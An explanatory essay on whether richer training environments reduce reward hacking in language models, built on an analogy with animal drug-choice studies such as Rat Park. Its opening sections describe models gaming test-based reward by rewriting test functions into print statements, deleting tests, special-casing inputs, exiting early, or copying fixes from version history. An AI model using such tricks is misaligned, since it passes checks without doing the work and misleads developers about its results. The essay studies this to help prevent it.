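# Do Richer Training Environments Make Reward Hacking Less Likely?

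## What are reward hacking and a richer environment?

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system gets high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its designers assign it, without doing what they wanted. It is a persistent problem in reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method that developers now use to teach language models to write code and solve mathematical problems. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote, in an assessment of break-ins by its own models during security tests, that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance". One idea for reducing it comes from research on drug taking. Rats and monkeys often take less of a drug when they can work for food or company instead. Perhaps an agent that can earn reward by doing the intended task will also exploit loopholes less.

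### How reward changes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by taking actions in an environment and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. *Part 1* of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial defines the policy as the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. For a language model that writes code, the environment is a programming problem and the computer that runs the answer, and the action is the text the model produces. The reward usually comes from tests. It might be 1 if the program passes them all and 0 if it fails any.

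Policy gradient methods adjust the policy after each batch of rollouts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the core of these methods as a single product, which in the notation for language models reads:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy answers prompt x with response y. The ∇ term is the direction to move the parameters to make this response more probable. A is the advantage, or how much better the response did than the policy's average. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

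GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a popular way of estimating the advantage. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation (*ExTra*, 2026). If one of eight attempts at a problem passes the tests, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question that the model first solves on its tenth try, which contributes nothing to training if each question gets only eight rollouts.

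The formula doesn't account for how a rollout earned its reward. If the one passing attempt in eight passed by tampering with the tests, it still gets the +2.65. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) puts it, training reinforces a hack "just as it would reinforce a real solution".

### Loopholes, from a boat race to a test file

Reward hacking is also called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student copying someone else's homework to get the right answers. A loophole is the flaw that the behaviour exploits. In the student's case, the loophole is that the teacher rewards right answers without checking where they came from. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm. A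 better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

The classic case is a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The point of the game is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and progress round the course earns nothing directly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on the score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn the boat in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Honest reward was available throughout, since targets lined the course, but circling earned more than completing the race could. Any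 claim that honest reward crowds out hacking therefore has to account for how much reward each one gives.

More recently, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode in *From Rebound to Remedy*. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. Wu and Tang also gave the models write access to the function that runs the tests, but never prompted them to use it. The models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step. Most attempts failed because the new tests still checked the answer and the models' programs failed the check. After about 25 training steps, successful rewrites became dominant. By then the models were replacing the checks with statements that only print text, so any program would pass.

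Wu and Tang left that loophole open on purpose and don't suggest that real training systems usually do. But loopholes also appear by accident. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with a mixture of tasks, describes models that looked up the official fix in a project's version history, and one that copied the code it was supposed to write from a leftover build folder. *Coding or Cheating?* also lists deleting the tests, writing special answers for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

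The usual measure of reward hacking is the hack rate, the share of attempts in which the agent exploits a loophole, but researchers count hacks in different ways. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) counts a program as a hack if it comes with a test function weaker than the real tests, even when the program also solves the problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants loopholes in text-based games so that software can detect each use, and counts a whole series of games as hacked if the agent hacked in any one of them. A hack rate of 20% can therefore mean different things in the two papers, which makes comparisons within one experiment more informative than comparisons between experiments.

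### Drugs, food and honest reward

A reinforcer is anything, such as food or cocaine, that makes an animal repeat the behaviour that produced it. In a self-administration experiment, the animal doses itself, typically by pressing a lever, and the experimenters record how much it takes. An alternative reinforcer is a second reward that the animal can work for instead of the drug. *A Behavioral Economic Characterization of the Impact of the COVID-19 Quarantine* points out that many reinforcers compete for behaviour at any moment, and that laboratory studies often pick a single one, usually food, to represent all the rest. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* reviews 67 choice studies. Of these, 41 offered a non-drug alternative, which was food in 38 studies and saccharin or sucrose in the other three.

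*Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* cites a dozen studies in which rats and monkeys self-administered less of a drug when another reward was available. Food and social contact have this effect with opioids, according to *Effects of pharmacological and environmental manipulations on choice between fentanyl and shock*. The paper links such findings to contingency management, a treatment that offers people money or another reward as an alternative to the drug. In the first experiment to offer a choice between cocaine and food, however, rhesus monkeys chose cocaine almost every time, even as they lost weight.

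In the analogy with machines, the loophole corresponds to the drug, and honest reward, meaning reward earned by doing the intended task, corresponds to the food or company. Others have made part of this comparison before. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) compared the CoastRunners boat to rats that, in a 1950s experiment, pressed a lever as often as 1,920 times an hour to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" because models that had hacked once in a series of games almost always hacked again. Both comparisons are about how hard the behaviour is to stop once it has begun. The hypothesis about richer environments is instead that an agent will exploit a loophole less when honest reward is more available, even if the loophole stays open.

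Cocaine and food are different goods, and a rat that has eaten has less use for more food. In the training setup of Deng and colleagues, by contrast, a program earns the same 3 points whether it passes the real tests or satisfies the loophole's weaker check, and points don't become less valuable to the agent as it earns more. It is therefore far from clear that a reward-maximising learner should respond as a rat does.

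### Four meanings of "richer"

"Richer" can refer to at least four changes to an agent's situation, and we can learn little about one from evidence about another. The loophole has to stay open in all four, because an agent with nothing to exploit can't show whether it would have left a loophole alone. *Maco-RL* dealt with its hacks by removing the version history and leftover copies of the code, which is sensible engineering but doesn't test whether the agent would hack less in a richer environment.

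The most direct change is to make honest reward easier to earn on the same kind of task, for instance by setting easier problems. This raises the honest success rate, the share of honest attempts that earn the reward. If the hypothesis is right, the hack rate should fall, or hacking should take over later in training. If an agent that could solve most of its problems exploits the loophole as much as before, that is evidence against the hypothesis. A fair test also keeps the loophole as easy to find and as highly rewarded as before, which is hard to guarantee when the tasks themselves change. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, shows the difficulty. Across its tasks, judges classed the agent's final solution as a hack in 57.1% of their decisions. The figure fell as datasets grew, which the paper attributes to honest patterns being easier to find in larger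 datasets. Yet one of the lowest rates, 16.3%, came from a classification task whose data contained no honest pattern to find.

Designers can instead keep the task equally hard and add another rewarded option, such as a small reward for declining a problem. This is the closest equivalent to the food lever in a drug experiment. A lower hack rate with an unchanged honest success rate would support the hypothesis. But if the agent declines problems it would otherwise have tried honestly and still hacks the rest, the new option reduces honest work without reducing hacking.

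Developers can also add tasks that have no loophole to the training mix. This is like giving a rat only the drug lever on some days and only food on others. GRPO compares each rollout with others for the same prompt, so reward earned on the added tasks never enters the average for the task with the loophole. The added tasks can affect hacking only through the parameters that all the tasks share, as behaviour learned on one task carries over to another. Deng and colleagues include this kind of carry-over in their training simulator, where hacks also spread between prompts. For the CoastRunners boat, OpenAI suggested training an agent on many similar games, from which it might infer that the goal is to finish the race. OpenAI also warned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never a big deal.

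Testing whether a wider mix of tasks reduces hacking requires measuring the hack rate on the original task. Suppose an agent hacks 60% of its attempts there, and the developers add an equal number of attempts at tasks without loopholes. The overall hack rate drops to 30% even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Comparing runs of equal length can also mislead, because a mixed run spends fewer steps on the original task. A result supports the hypothesis only if the agent hacks that task less than it would under single-task training, after the same amount of practice on it. *Maco-RL* doesn't settle the matter, because nobody ran the same training on a single task for comparison.

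The loosest meaning is that the agent's surroundings are more varied or stimulating, whether or not they offer a competing reward. For animals, this is environmental enrichment, such as adding companions, space or objects to a bare cage, as in the Rat Park experiments on housing and morphine. For an agent, the counterpart would be more varied wording, files and tools around a task whose rewards are unchanged. A richer environment in this sense should reduce hacking even when the honest success rate and the rewarded options stay the same. If the benefit disappears once those are equal, it came from a competing reward, and variety had no effect by itself. In papers on environment diversity, the number and variety of tasks or settings in training, this effect can be hard to separate from that of a wider task mix because the two often change together.

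### Preventing hacking and delaying it

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. An environment delays hacking if it moves this step later, and prevents hacking if it keeps the hacking rate low however long training continues, even though the loophole remains exploitable.

Preventing reward hacking and delaying it can look identical in a single short run. When a run never reaches the halfway mark, Deng and colleagues record its final training step as the onset, so a run that would never have reached the mark gets the same figure as one that was about to. They also found that even a policy that hardly hacks before training may discover the exploit and amplify it quickly, and that repeated runs of the same recipe reach onset at different times. Good evidence of prevention would be several long runs in which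 the hack rate is flat or falling at the end.

Research on addiction has a related gap. Earlier work had shown that alternatives reduce drug use, but it was unclear whether they help animals stop. To investigate this, Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, also gave some of their cocaine-taking rats access to sucrose.

Delaying reward hacking can still be useful, because developers who watch for it can end training before it takes over. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose new orderings of the same training problems, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orderings. Before onset, the models trained on the new orderings also produced correct programs without hacking more often, a relative gain of 4.7%.

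## Did Rat Park show that better surroundings reduce drug use?

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Bruce Alexander and several colleagues kept a colony of rats in Rat Park, a large enclosure at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia. They reported that the colony rats drank less morphine than rats living alone in cages. *The Vancouver Sun* covered the work in June 1978 under the headline "Contented Rat Rejects Heroin", according to Gibson's history of the experiments, *The Cage of Modernity* (2026). Gage and Sumnall note in *Rat Park*, a critical review, that TED talks, a comic and campaigns for drug law reform have since spread the story.

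Rat Park was an example of environmental enrichment. The experimenters changed the rats' space, company and objects at once, and didn't set up any particular reward to compete with the drug.

### The cages and the colony

The colony lived in an open-topped plywood box with 8.8 square metres of floor, roughly 200 times the floor area of a standard laboratory cage. The box contained cedar shavings, empty cans and small boxes for hiding and nesting. The experimenters measured each caged rat's intake by weighing its two drinking bottles every day. The colony rats drank at the end of a tunnel just wide enough for one animal. A dispenser released another drop each time a rat lifted its head, and a camera recorded the dye mark on the rat's back along with the drop count.

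The 1978 experiment started with 10 caged rats and 22 colony rats. For three weeks all of them could choose between water and an unsweetened morphine solution, which is bitter, and both groups drank almost only water. Alexander's group then gave the rats only morphine solution for 57 days, except on four scattered days when they could also drink water. Next, the rats went through eight three-day cycles, each with a day of no fluid, a day of only morphine solution and a day of only water. Petrie (1985), in *Failure to Replicate an Environmental Effect of Morphine Hydrochloride Consumption*, traces these cycles to an earlier researcher, Nichols, who had found that caged rats put through them drank more and more morphine. Nichols believed the rats were learning that drinking morphine relieved their withdrawal.

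On four choice days spread among the cycles, the caged rats drank about eight times as much morphine as the colony rats. This figure comes from *Adult, Infant, and Animal Addiction* (Peele, 1985), a chapter Stanton Peele wrote with Alexander and others. Over the four days, the caged rats' intake rose and the colony rats' intake fell slightly. Lighter earlier exposure doesn't explain the colony rats' lower intake, because they had drunk more morphine than the caged rats during the forced period, an average of 18.6 mg per rat against 13.3 mg. But the groups were very small. Five females died during the experiment, and the group with the highest intake consisted of the two remaining caged females.

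In 1979 the group tested 36 rats that had never had morphine, and added sugar to the morphine solution to hide its bitterness. Caged and colony rats drank different amounts of morphine only when the solution was very sweet. In the phase when the rats drank the most morphine, caged males took 16 times as much per kilogram of body weight as colony males, and caged females took five times as much as colony females.

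In *Effect of Early and Later Colony Housing on Oral Ingestion of Morphine* (1981), Alexander, Beyerstein and colleagues then tested whether a rat's upbringing or its current home made the difference. They raised 16 males and 16 females from weaning, half in cages and half in the colony, and moved half of each group to the other housing at 65 days old, which produced four groups of four males and four females. From 80 days old, the rats could choose between water and a series of sweet solutions. The series began with plain sugar water, followed by sugar water with quinine, which is bitter and served as a control for taste. The rats were then offered four morphine solutions, decreasing from 1 mg to 0.15 mg per millilitre, and finally plain sugar water again.

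Current housing mattered far more than upbringing. At 0.5 mg per millilitre, males living in cages drank 19 times as much morphine as males living in the colony, and at 0.3 mg they drank six times as much. The colony males drank no less of the sugar and quinine solutions. For the 0.3 mg phase Alexander and colleagues printed every male's daily intake, which gives these averages for the four males in each group:

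| Housing until day 65 | Housing during the test | First day (mg/kg) | Fifth day (mg/kg) | Five-day average (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage | Cage | 71.9 | 31.8 | 41.1 |
| Colony | Cage | 90.5 | 64.8 | 58.5 |
| Cage | Colony | 3.7 | 25.5 | 14.7 |
| Colony | Colony | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Current housing had a large effect on average morphine drinking over five days, but the effect is less clear in the daily figures. Males that had moved from cages into the colony drank almost seven times as much morphine on the fifth day as on the first, and by then they weren't far below the males that had always lived in cages. With four animals in a group, this rise could be noise. Alexander and colleagues noticed it and warned that the housing effect might shrink in a longer test. The rats had each solution for only five days, so the experiment can't show whether the colony prevented heavier drinking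 or just delayed it.

The results for females were weaker. At 0.3 mg, colony females drank significantly less morphine on all three measures (grams of solution, dose per kilogram, and share of total fluid), but at 0.5 and 0.15 mg only the share of total fluid differed significantly. Colony females also tended to drink less of the quinine solution, so a dislike of bitter drinks may explain some of the gap. After a statistical correction for this, three of the five differences remained significant.

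### Did the rats want the morphine?

In all three experiments the rats had to swallow the drug, and a rat that drinks sweetened morphine may be drinking it for the sugar. Bozarth, Murray and Wise (1989) note in *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine* that some researchers dispute what drinking studies reveal about a drug's appeal. Injection into a vein is less controversial because taste plays no part.

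Alexander's own laboratory produced some of the best evidence for this worry. In one experiment that Peele describes, rats could choose between two sweetened solutions, one bitter from morphine and the other about equally bitter from quinine. Females in both types of housing drank the two about equally at first, then took very little morphine for the next 19 days. In a follow-up with caged rats only, about half the animals settled on the quinine solution even though it was now the more bitter of the two. When the experimenters added naltrexone, a drug that blocks morphine's effects, to both bottles, the quinine drinkers quickly switched to the morphine solution. They had apparently been avoiding morphine's effects, contrary to the idea that living in cages makes rats crave the drug.

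On this evidence, the sweetened experiments measured how much morphine a rat would tolerate to get sugar, and the colony rats tolerated less. Tolerating morphine to get sugar is quite different from being addicted to morphine. This objection doesn't apply to the 1978 experiment, which used unsweetened morphine, but those rats drank it only after weeks of being forced to.

Another problem, which Gage and Sumnall raise, is that the experimenters weighed bottles in the cages but counted drops in the colony, so an error in either method could look like an effect of housing. If the cage bottles leaked more than the experimenters allowed for, the caged rats would seem to drink more morphine than they did. The water figures didn't show the same pattern, which makes such an error somewhat less likely. Gage and Sumnall also point out that males and females lived together in the colony, and that the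 papers don't explain what happened to any pups. Pregnancy and nursing change how much a female drinks. Bozarth and colleagues suggest that dominant rats may also have kept others away from the drinking tunnel.

The equipment was also unreliable. A measurement error spoiled one phase of the 1978 experiment, and in 1981 an electronic fault destroyed eight of the 31 days of colony data. Three of the lost days fell in the five-day phase at 0.5 mg, so the 19-fold difference is based on two days of drinking. The sixfold difference at 0.3 mg is more trustworthy because that phase lost no data.

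### The failed replication

In 1981 and 1982 the laboratory rebuilt the colony and installed a computer-controlled drinking system. Bruce Petrie used it to repeat the sweetened-morphine test for a doctorate, with Alexander on the supervising committee, and later published the results as Petrie (1996), in *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption*. Petrie ran the test twice, each time with about 20 caged rats and 20 colony rats, which makes the groups larger than in any of the original experiments except for the 1978 colony. On the second run Petrie removed the computer system and weighed two large fluid reservoirs by hand, in case the automatic equipment had distorted the results. The rats drank these amounts, in grams per day:

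| Sweetened solution | Computer system: caged | Computer system: colony | Reservoirs: caged | Reservoirs: colony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinine (control) | 33.4 | 75.0 | 26.3 | 10.4 |
| Morphine, 1.0 mg/ml | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Morphine, 0.5 mg/ml | 0.5 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| Morphine, 0.25 mg/ml | 15.7 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 10.9 |
| Morphine, 0.125 mg/ml | 30.2 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 33.1 |

With the computer system, the colony rats drank at least as much morphine as the caged rats at every strength. With the reservoirs, the caged rats drank more of the three weaker solutions, the same direction Alexander's group had found. Petrie couldn't test those differences for significance, because a shared reservoir gives only one total for the whole colony. In that run, the colony rats also drank much less of the quinine solution, so taste could explain much of the gap. Petrie counted both runs as failures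 to replicate.

The colony rats drank about as much morphine as Alexander's had, but the caged rats drank far less than those in the 1981 study. Petrie proposed a genetic explanation. Alexander's group had collected the 1981 data between April and July 1979, and that November the supplier, Charles River Canada, replaced its breeding colony of Wistar rats. Other Canadian researchers told Petrie that the new rats also drank much less alcohol than the old ones. If the new rats were less inclined to take drugs, even the caged ones would have drunk little morphine, so better housing could not have reduced their drinking by much.

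The explanation is plausible, but Petrie had only the new rats and couldn't compare the two lines directly. Even if it is correct, it gives little support to the popular version of Rat Park, because an effect that disappears when a supplier changes its breeding stock doesn't hold for rats in general, let alone for people.

Peele reports that the laboratory also found no housing effect with etonitazene, a tasteless opioid, or in two later morphine experiments, which may overlap with Petrie's. It then replicated the 1978 result in a different strain, Sprague-Dawley rats, but the chapter gives no figures. Alexander and the other contributors conceded that the effect was not "as robust as it originally appeared".

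### Evidence from other laboratories

*Have we reproduced Rat Park?* (Khoo, 2020) reviewed the wider research and concluded that nobody had successfully repeated the original experiments, whose methods fall short of current standards. Khoo still thinks other kinds of experiments support the underlying idea well. In Khoo's judgement, enrichment reliably reduces opioid consumption and can reduce the use of other drugs. But several papers found no effect, and the outcome varies with the drug and with the animals' genes, age and sex.

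"Reliably" is a strong word given those exceptions. Gage and Sumnall describe an early one, a 1976 experiment in which enriched and deprived rats drank the same amount of morphine and the enriched rats drank more cocaine.

Bozarth and colleagues avoided the problem of taste by letting rats inject themselves with heroin. They housed adult male rats either alone or in groups of ten, with almost exactly the same floor space per animal, so the main difference was company. For two hours a day, five days a week, each rat went into a chamber where pressing a single lever sent the drug into a vein. Twenty-two solitary rats and 17 grouped rats completed the five weeks.

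The solitary rats took significantly more heroin in the second, third and fourth weeks, but the difference had gone by the fifth. In the first week, 63% of the solitary rats and 35% of the grouped rats pressed more than rats that received only salt water, rising to 91% and 82% by the last week. Living in a group delayed heroin taking but did not prevent it. An experimenter who stopped after four weeks would have reported a protective effect, which may partly explain why this literature looks inconsistent.

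Bozarth and colleagues repeated the procedure with cocaine, using 10 solitary and 14 grouped rats, and found no significant difference in intake at any point in the five weeks. Gage and Sumnall describe the cocaine result as closer to Rat Park's, with grouped rats failing to take up the drug consistently, but Bozarth's paper reports similar intake in both groups.

Recent work gives enrichment more support, at least for opioids. Higginbotham, Dearman and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Enrichment Attenuates Fentanyl-Seeking Behavior and Protects against Stress-Induced Reinstatement*, tested whether objects help an animal that has no companions. They housed 37 rats of both sexes individually, 19 in plain cages and 18 in cages with five kinds of item, including hay, gnawing sticks and a shelter or toy that changed every week. The enrichment began three to five days before the rats could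 first press a lever for fentanyl and continued throughout the experiment.

The rats had 15 two-hour sessions with fentanyl. In the first five, at a higher dose, both groups learned to press for the drug, and with males and females combined, their intake didn't differ. Over the next ten sessions, at a lower dose, the enriched rats took significantly less. Higginbotham and colleagues then disconnected the drug for seven sessions. The enriched rats gave up pressing sooner, with the clearest gap on the second day. Finally, the experimenters injected every rat with yohimbine, a drug that provokes a stress response. Both groups started pressing again, but the enriched rats pressed less.

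The fentanyl result is more reliable than Rat Park's. The experimenters assigned rats to housing at random, measured intake the same way in both groups and used larger groups than the 1981 study. But enriched rats still learned to take fentanyl, and the experimenters offered the drug for only 15 days, whereas the difference between groups in Bozarth and colleagues' heroin study took 25 sessions to disappear.

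Housing may also affect how strongly a rat seeks a drug after a break. Altshuler, Garcia and Li (2021), in *Incubation of Oxycodone Craving Following Adult-Onset and Adolescent-Onset Oxycodone Self-Administration*, trained male rats to inject themselves with the opioid oxycodone for six hours a day over ten days. In one experiment 47 rats lived alone, and in another 26 rats lived four to a cage, without added objects. Both experiments included adolescents and adults. One day after the last dose, and again after 15 days, they tested the rats in a chamber where pressing the lever produced the light and tone that had accompanied the drug, but no oxycodone.

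Drug seeking usually grows over the first weeks without the drug, and it grew in both the grouped and the solitary rats. On day 1 the grouped rats sought oxycodone as much as the solitary rats, but on day 15 they sought it less. The study is weak evidence on whether group housing stops rats from taking oxycodone in the first place, because Altshuler and colleagues dropped any rat that averaged 20 infusions or fewer during training. If group housing had put some rats off the drug altogether, the results would not include them. The two types of housing were also tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the batches of rats could have contributed to the gap on day 15.

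### Why housing studies can't isolate competition between rewards

A more rewarding alternative can only draw a rat away from a drug if it is available when the rat decides whether to take the drug. In most of these experiments, it wasn't. Bozarth and colleagues took each rat away from its companions and put it in a chamber with one lever. The chambers in the fentanyl and oxycodone studies had two levers, but one did nothing. The toys and cage mates stayed in the home cage, so any effect of enrichment in these studies must have come from changing the rat beforehand. The closest machine equivalent would be an agent whose earlier training affects how it behaves when a loophole is the only source of reward.

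Rat Park is the exception, since its rats could drink morphine or do something else at any hour. Alexander and colleagues favoured the explanation that colony rats avoid morphine because it interferes with nest building, mating and fighting, which are rewarding in themselves. Colony rats that had been forced to drink morphine did fight and mate less. Their explanation differs slightly from ordinary competition, in which a rat picks one reward over another. Morphine would interfere with the other activities while its effects lasted, so a rat with more to do would lose more by drinking it.

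The laboratory also tested which features of the colony mattered. Peele reports that putting two or four rats in one moderately large cage did not change how much morphine each drank. Giving a single rat a pen more than 65 times the size of a standard cage made no difference either. Male-female pairs in the large pens drank less, as one would expect if the protection came from activities that need both room and a partner. When the experimenters repeated the comparison with caged pairs included, the penned pairs again drank less than the caged rats, but this time so did single rats in pens. The groups in that repeat also differed in how much quinine solution they drank before the morphine began, so taste may have affected the results.

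Another possible explanation is that solitary rats take opioids to relieve the stress of being alone. In the fentanyl experiment, enriched rats had lower levels of the stress hormone corticosterone, though the difference came mainly from the females. Rats with higher levels pressed the lever more in the final test, after the yohimbine injection, but hormone levels were unrelated to how much the rats pressed while fentanyl was still available. Peele's chapter also describes experiments in which up to 14 days of electric shocks didn't make caged rats drink more methadone. So stress may contribute to relapse without explaining ordinary intake.

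Housing can also change how strongly a drug acts. Khoo notes that research from the time of Rat Park often found isolated rats less sensitive to drugs. An isolated rat might therefore drink more morphine because it needed more to get the same effect, even if it wanted that effect no more than a colony rat did. Colony rats would then drink less because each dose affected them more strongly, not because they had other rewards.

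A rat's surroundings after weaning affect how its brain develops, which further complicates the results. Upbringing can't explain all of them, because current housing mattered more in the 1981 experiment, and Higginbotham and colleagues began their enrichment when the rats were already 10 to 14 weeks old. But in the 1981 experiment, early isolation did raise morphine drinking among colony males at the weakest concentration, and many enrichment studies don't separate early from current housing.

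To isolate competition, an experimenter would keep the housing the same and change only the other rewards available alongside the drug. This is hard to do in a colony. Bozarth and colleagues considered testing their rats in groups, but the infusion lines would have tangled, and rats chew through a connected cagemate's line. Choice experiments avoid these problems by testing one rat at a time, with one lever for the drug and another for food or access to a companion.

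## When do animals choose another reward over a drug?

When rats can have only one of two rewards, most choose sweetened water over cocaine, and time with another rat over heroin. But monkeys have chosen cocaine over food while losing weight, and rats offered either alcohol or company mostly took the alcohol. The choice depends on how hard each reward is to get, whether the two rewards serve the same purpose, what the animal can get outside the experiment, and how many choices it has.

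### Choosing between two levers

A rat in one of these experiments usually has a thin tube in a vein and sits in a chamber with two retractable levers, one for the drug and one for the alternative. Both levers extend when a trial begins. As soon as the rat earns either reward, both withdraw, often for eight to ten minutes. The experimenters calculate the share of choices that went to the drug.

This share is a better guide to what the animal wants than how fast it presses. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* explains that animals press fastest for medium doses and more slowly for large ones, yet almost always take the larger dose when they can choose between the two. A large dose might, for example, impair an animal's movement, which would slow its pressing on both levers without necessarily changing the drug's share.

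Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, offered 43 rats a choice between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. None of the rats had tried either before. Each daily session had 12 trials, 10 minutes apart. In the first four, only one lever appeared at a time, so the rats could sample each reward twice. In the other eight, they chose between a dose of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to the sweetened water.

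By the second day the rats reliably preferred saccharin, and 94% of them ended up preferring it. They chose cocaine about 15.6% of the time on average. This may overstate their interest in the drug, because nine other rats, given a saccharin lever and an inactive lever, chose the inactive one 8.3% of the time.

The rats did find cocaine rewarding, since they came to prefer its lever when the other lever gave nothing or plain water. Lenoir and colleagues also raised the cocaine dose sixfold and delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds to offset its faster effect, but neither change reversed the preference for saccharin. Eleven more rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks, during which their daily intake rose from roughly 7 mg to 26 mg. These rats also soon preferred saccharin.

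Lenoir and colleagues pooled 18 earlier papers and found that cocaine raised dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, far more than sweet drinks did. If rats simply chose whatever released the most dopamine, they would have chosen cocaine over the sweet drinks. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that cocaine also activates stress pathways, but don't settle on one.

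Marco Venniro and colleagues gave rats two levers, one that delivered heroin or methamphetamine and one that opened a door to another rat. The rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine, according to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019).

Venniro's *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) reports that rats chose company over a drug whether or not they were housed with other rats, so loneliness alone probably doesn't explain the choice. The result also held for both sexes, across drugs and doses, and in rats that scored high on a test of addiction-like behaviour. This preference weakened when the experimenters delayed the company or punished the rats for choosing it.

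### Animals that chose the drug

In a 1978 experiment by Aigner and Balster, monkeys chose cocaine over food. Every 15 minutes, day and night, they could have either an injection of cocaine or five grams of food. The experimenters stopped after eight days because they feared for the monkeys' health.

Lenoir and colleagues point out that most monkey experiments offered dry food with little or no sweetness, and that in some of them food required ten times as much effort as cocaine. These differences don't fully explain why monkeys chose cocaine, because in one experiment that offered both rewards on equal terms, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sucrose pellet. The pellet may have been too small, or primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rodents are.

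Rats don't always choose company over drugs either. Marchant, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Rats choose alcohol over social reward in an operant choice procedure*, trained male and female rats to work for a 20% alcohol solution and for 60 seconds with a partner of the same sex. The rats chose alcohol about 80% of the time, according to Kearns (2025), in *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice*. Venniro supplied the programs for the choice procedure, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation for this preference. The rats chose alcohol less often when it took more presses to get, when the solution was weaker, or when they had already had alcohol before the session.

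Company had some value to these rats, since they pressed for it when it was the only reward. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports the same preference in a different laboratory and strain. Company may even make alcohol more attractive. Tomie and colleagues found in 2004 that rats drank much more unsweetened alcohol when the experimenters occasionally gave them brief contact with another rat.

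The closest animal case to an agent tampering with its own reward is that of rats working for electrical brain stimulation in the 1950s. James Olds discovered the effect when a rat kept returning to the part of a table where it had received the current, according to *Ingestive Classics*, a history from SSIB, a society for research on eating and drinking.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) let rats eat only during one hour a day, when they had to choose between a lever that gave food and one that gave this stimulation. Some pressed for stimulation so persistently that they ate too little to survive. The current rewarded the rats without their having to eat, much as rewriting the tests let the models in Wu and Tang's experiment bypass a programming problem. So even an alternative that an animal needs to survive doesn't reliably protect it from a shortcut that is rewarding enough.

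### What the alternative costs

An animal pays for a reward in lever presses. A demand curve plots how much of a reward it takes at each price. At low prices, an increase makes the animal work harder, and its intake falls only a little. Beyond some price it stops making the extra effort, and intake falls quickly. Kearns uses a standard equation for this curve:

log Q = log Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1)

Here Q is the amount the animal takes at price C, Q₀ is the amount it would take if the reward were almost free, and k sets the range of the curve. The value of α, which is higher for luxuries than for necessities, determines how quickly intake falls as the price rises.

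In an experiment that Kearns reviews, Schwartz and colleagues let rats choose between heroin and saccharin. When each required one press, the rats chose saccharin on about 70% of trials. The experimenters then increased the number of presses for saccharin in steps and kept heroin at one press. When saccharin required 32 presses, the rats chose heroin on about 70% of trials.

The behavior of rats that could work for only one of these rewards at a time predicts this reversal. When each reward required one press, they took about 14 doses of heroin and 50 servings of saccharin, so heroin made up 22% of the total. When saccharin required 32 presses, they took only six servings. Combined with the 14 doses of heroin, that makes heroin's share 70%, the same as in the choice test.

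Whether the rats had come to prefer heroin depends on how one measures preference. They took it more often, but they made over 90% of their presses on the saccharin lever, up from about 70% when both rewards required the same number of presses. Similarly, when Marchant and colleagues' rats had to press 24 times for alcohol and once for company, they took the two about equally often but made about 95% of their presses for alcohol. The hack rate is a share of attempts, so it is closer to the share of choices than to the share of presses. Measured by choices, an alternative protects much less when it takes a lot of work.

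Other experiments also found that the choice depends on how many lever presses each reward requires. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, Cantin and colleagues kept cocaine at two presses and raised the requirement for saccharin to as much as 16 times that, until the rats preferred cocaine. By contrast, when Lenoir and colleagues raised the requirement for both rewards together, from two presses to eight, the preference for saccharin grew stronger.

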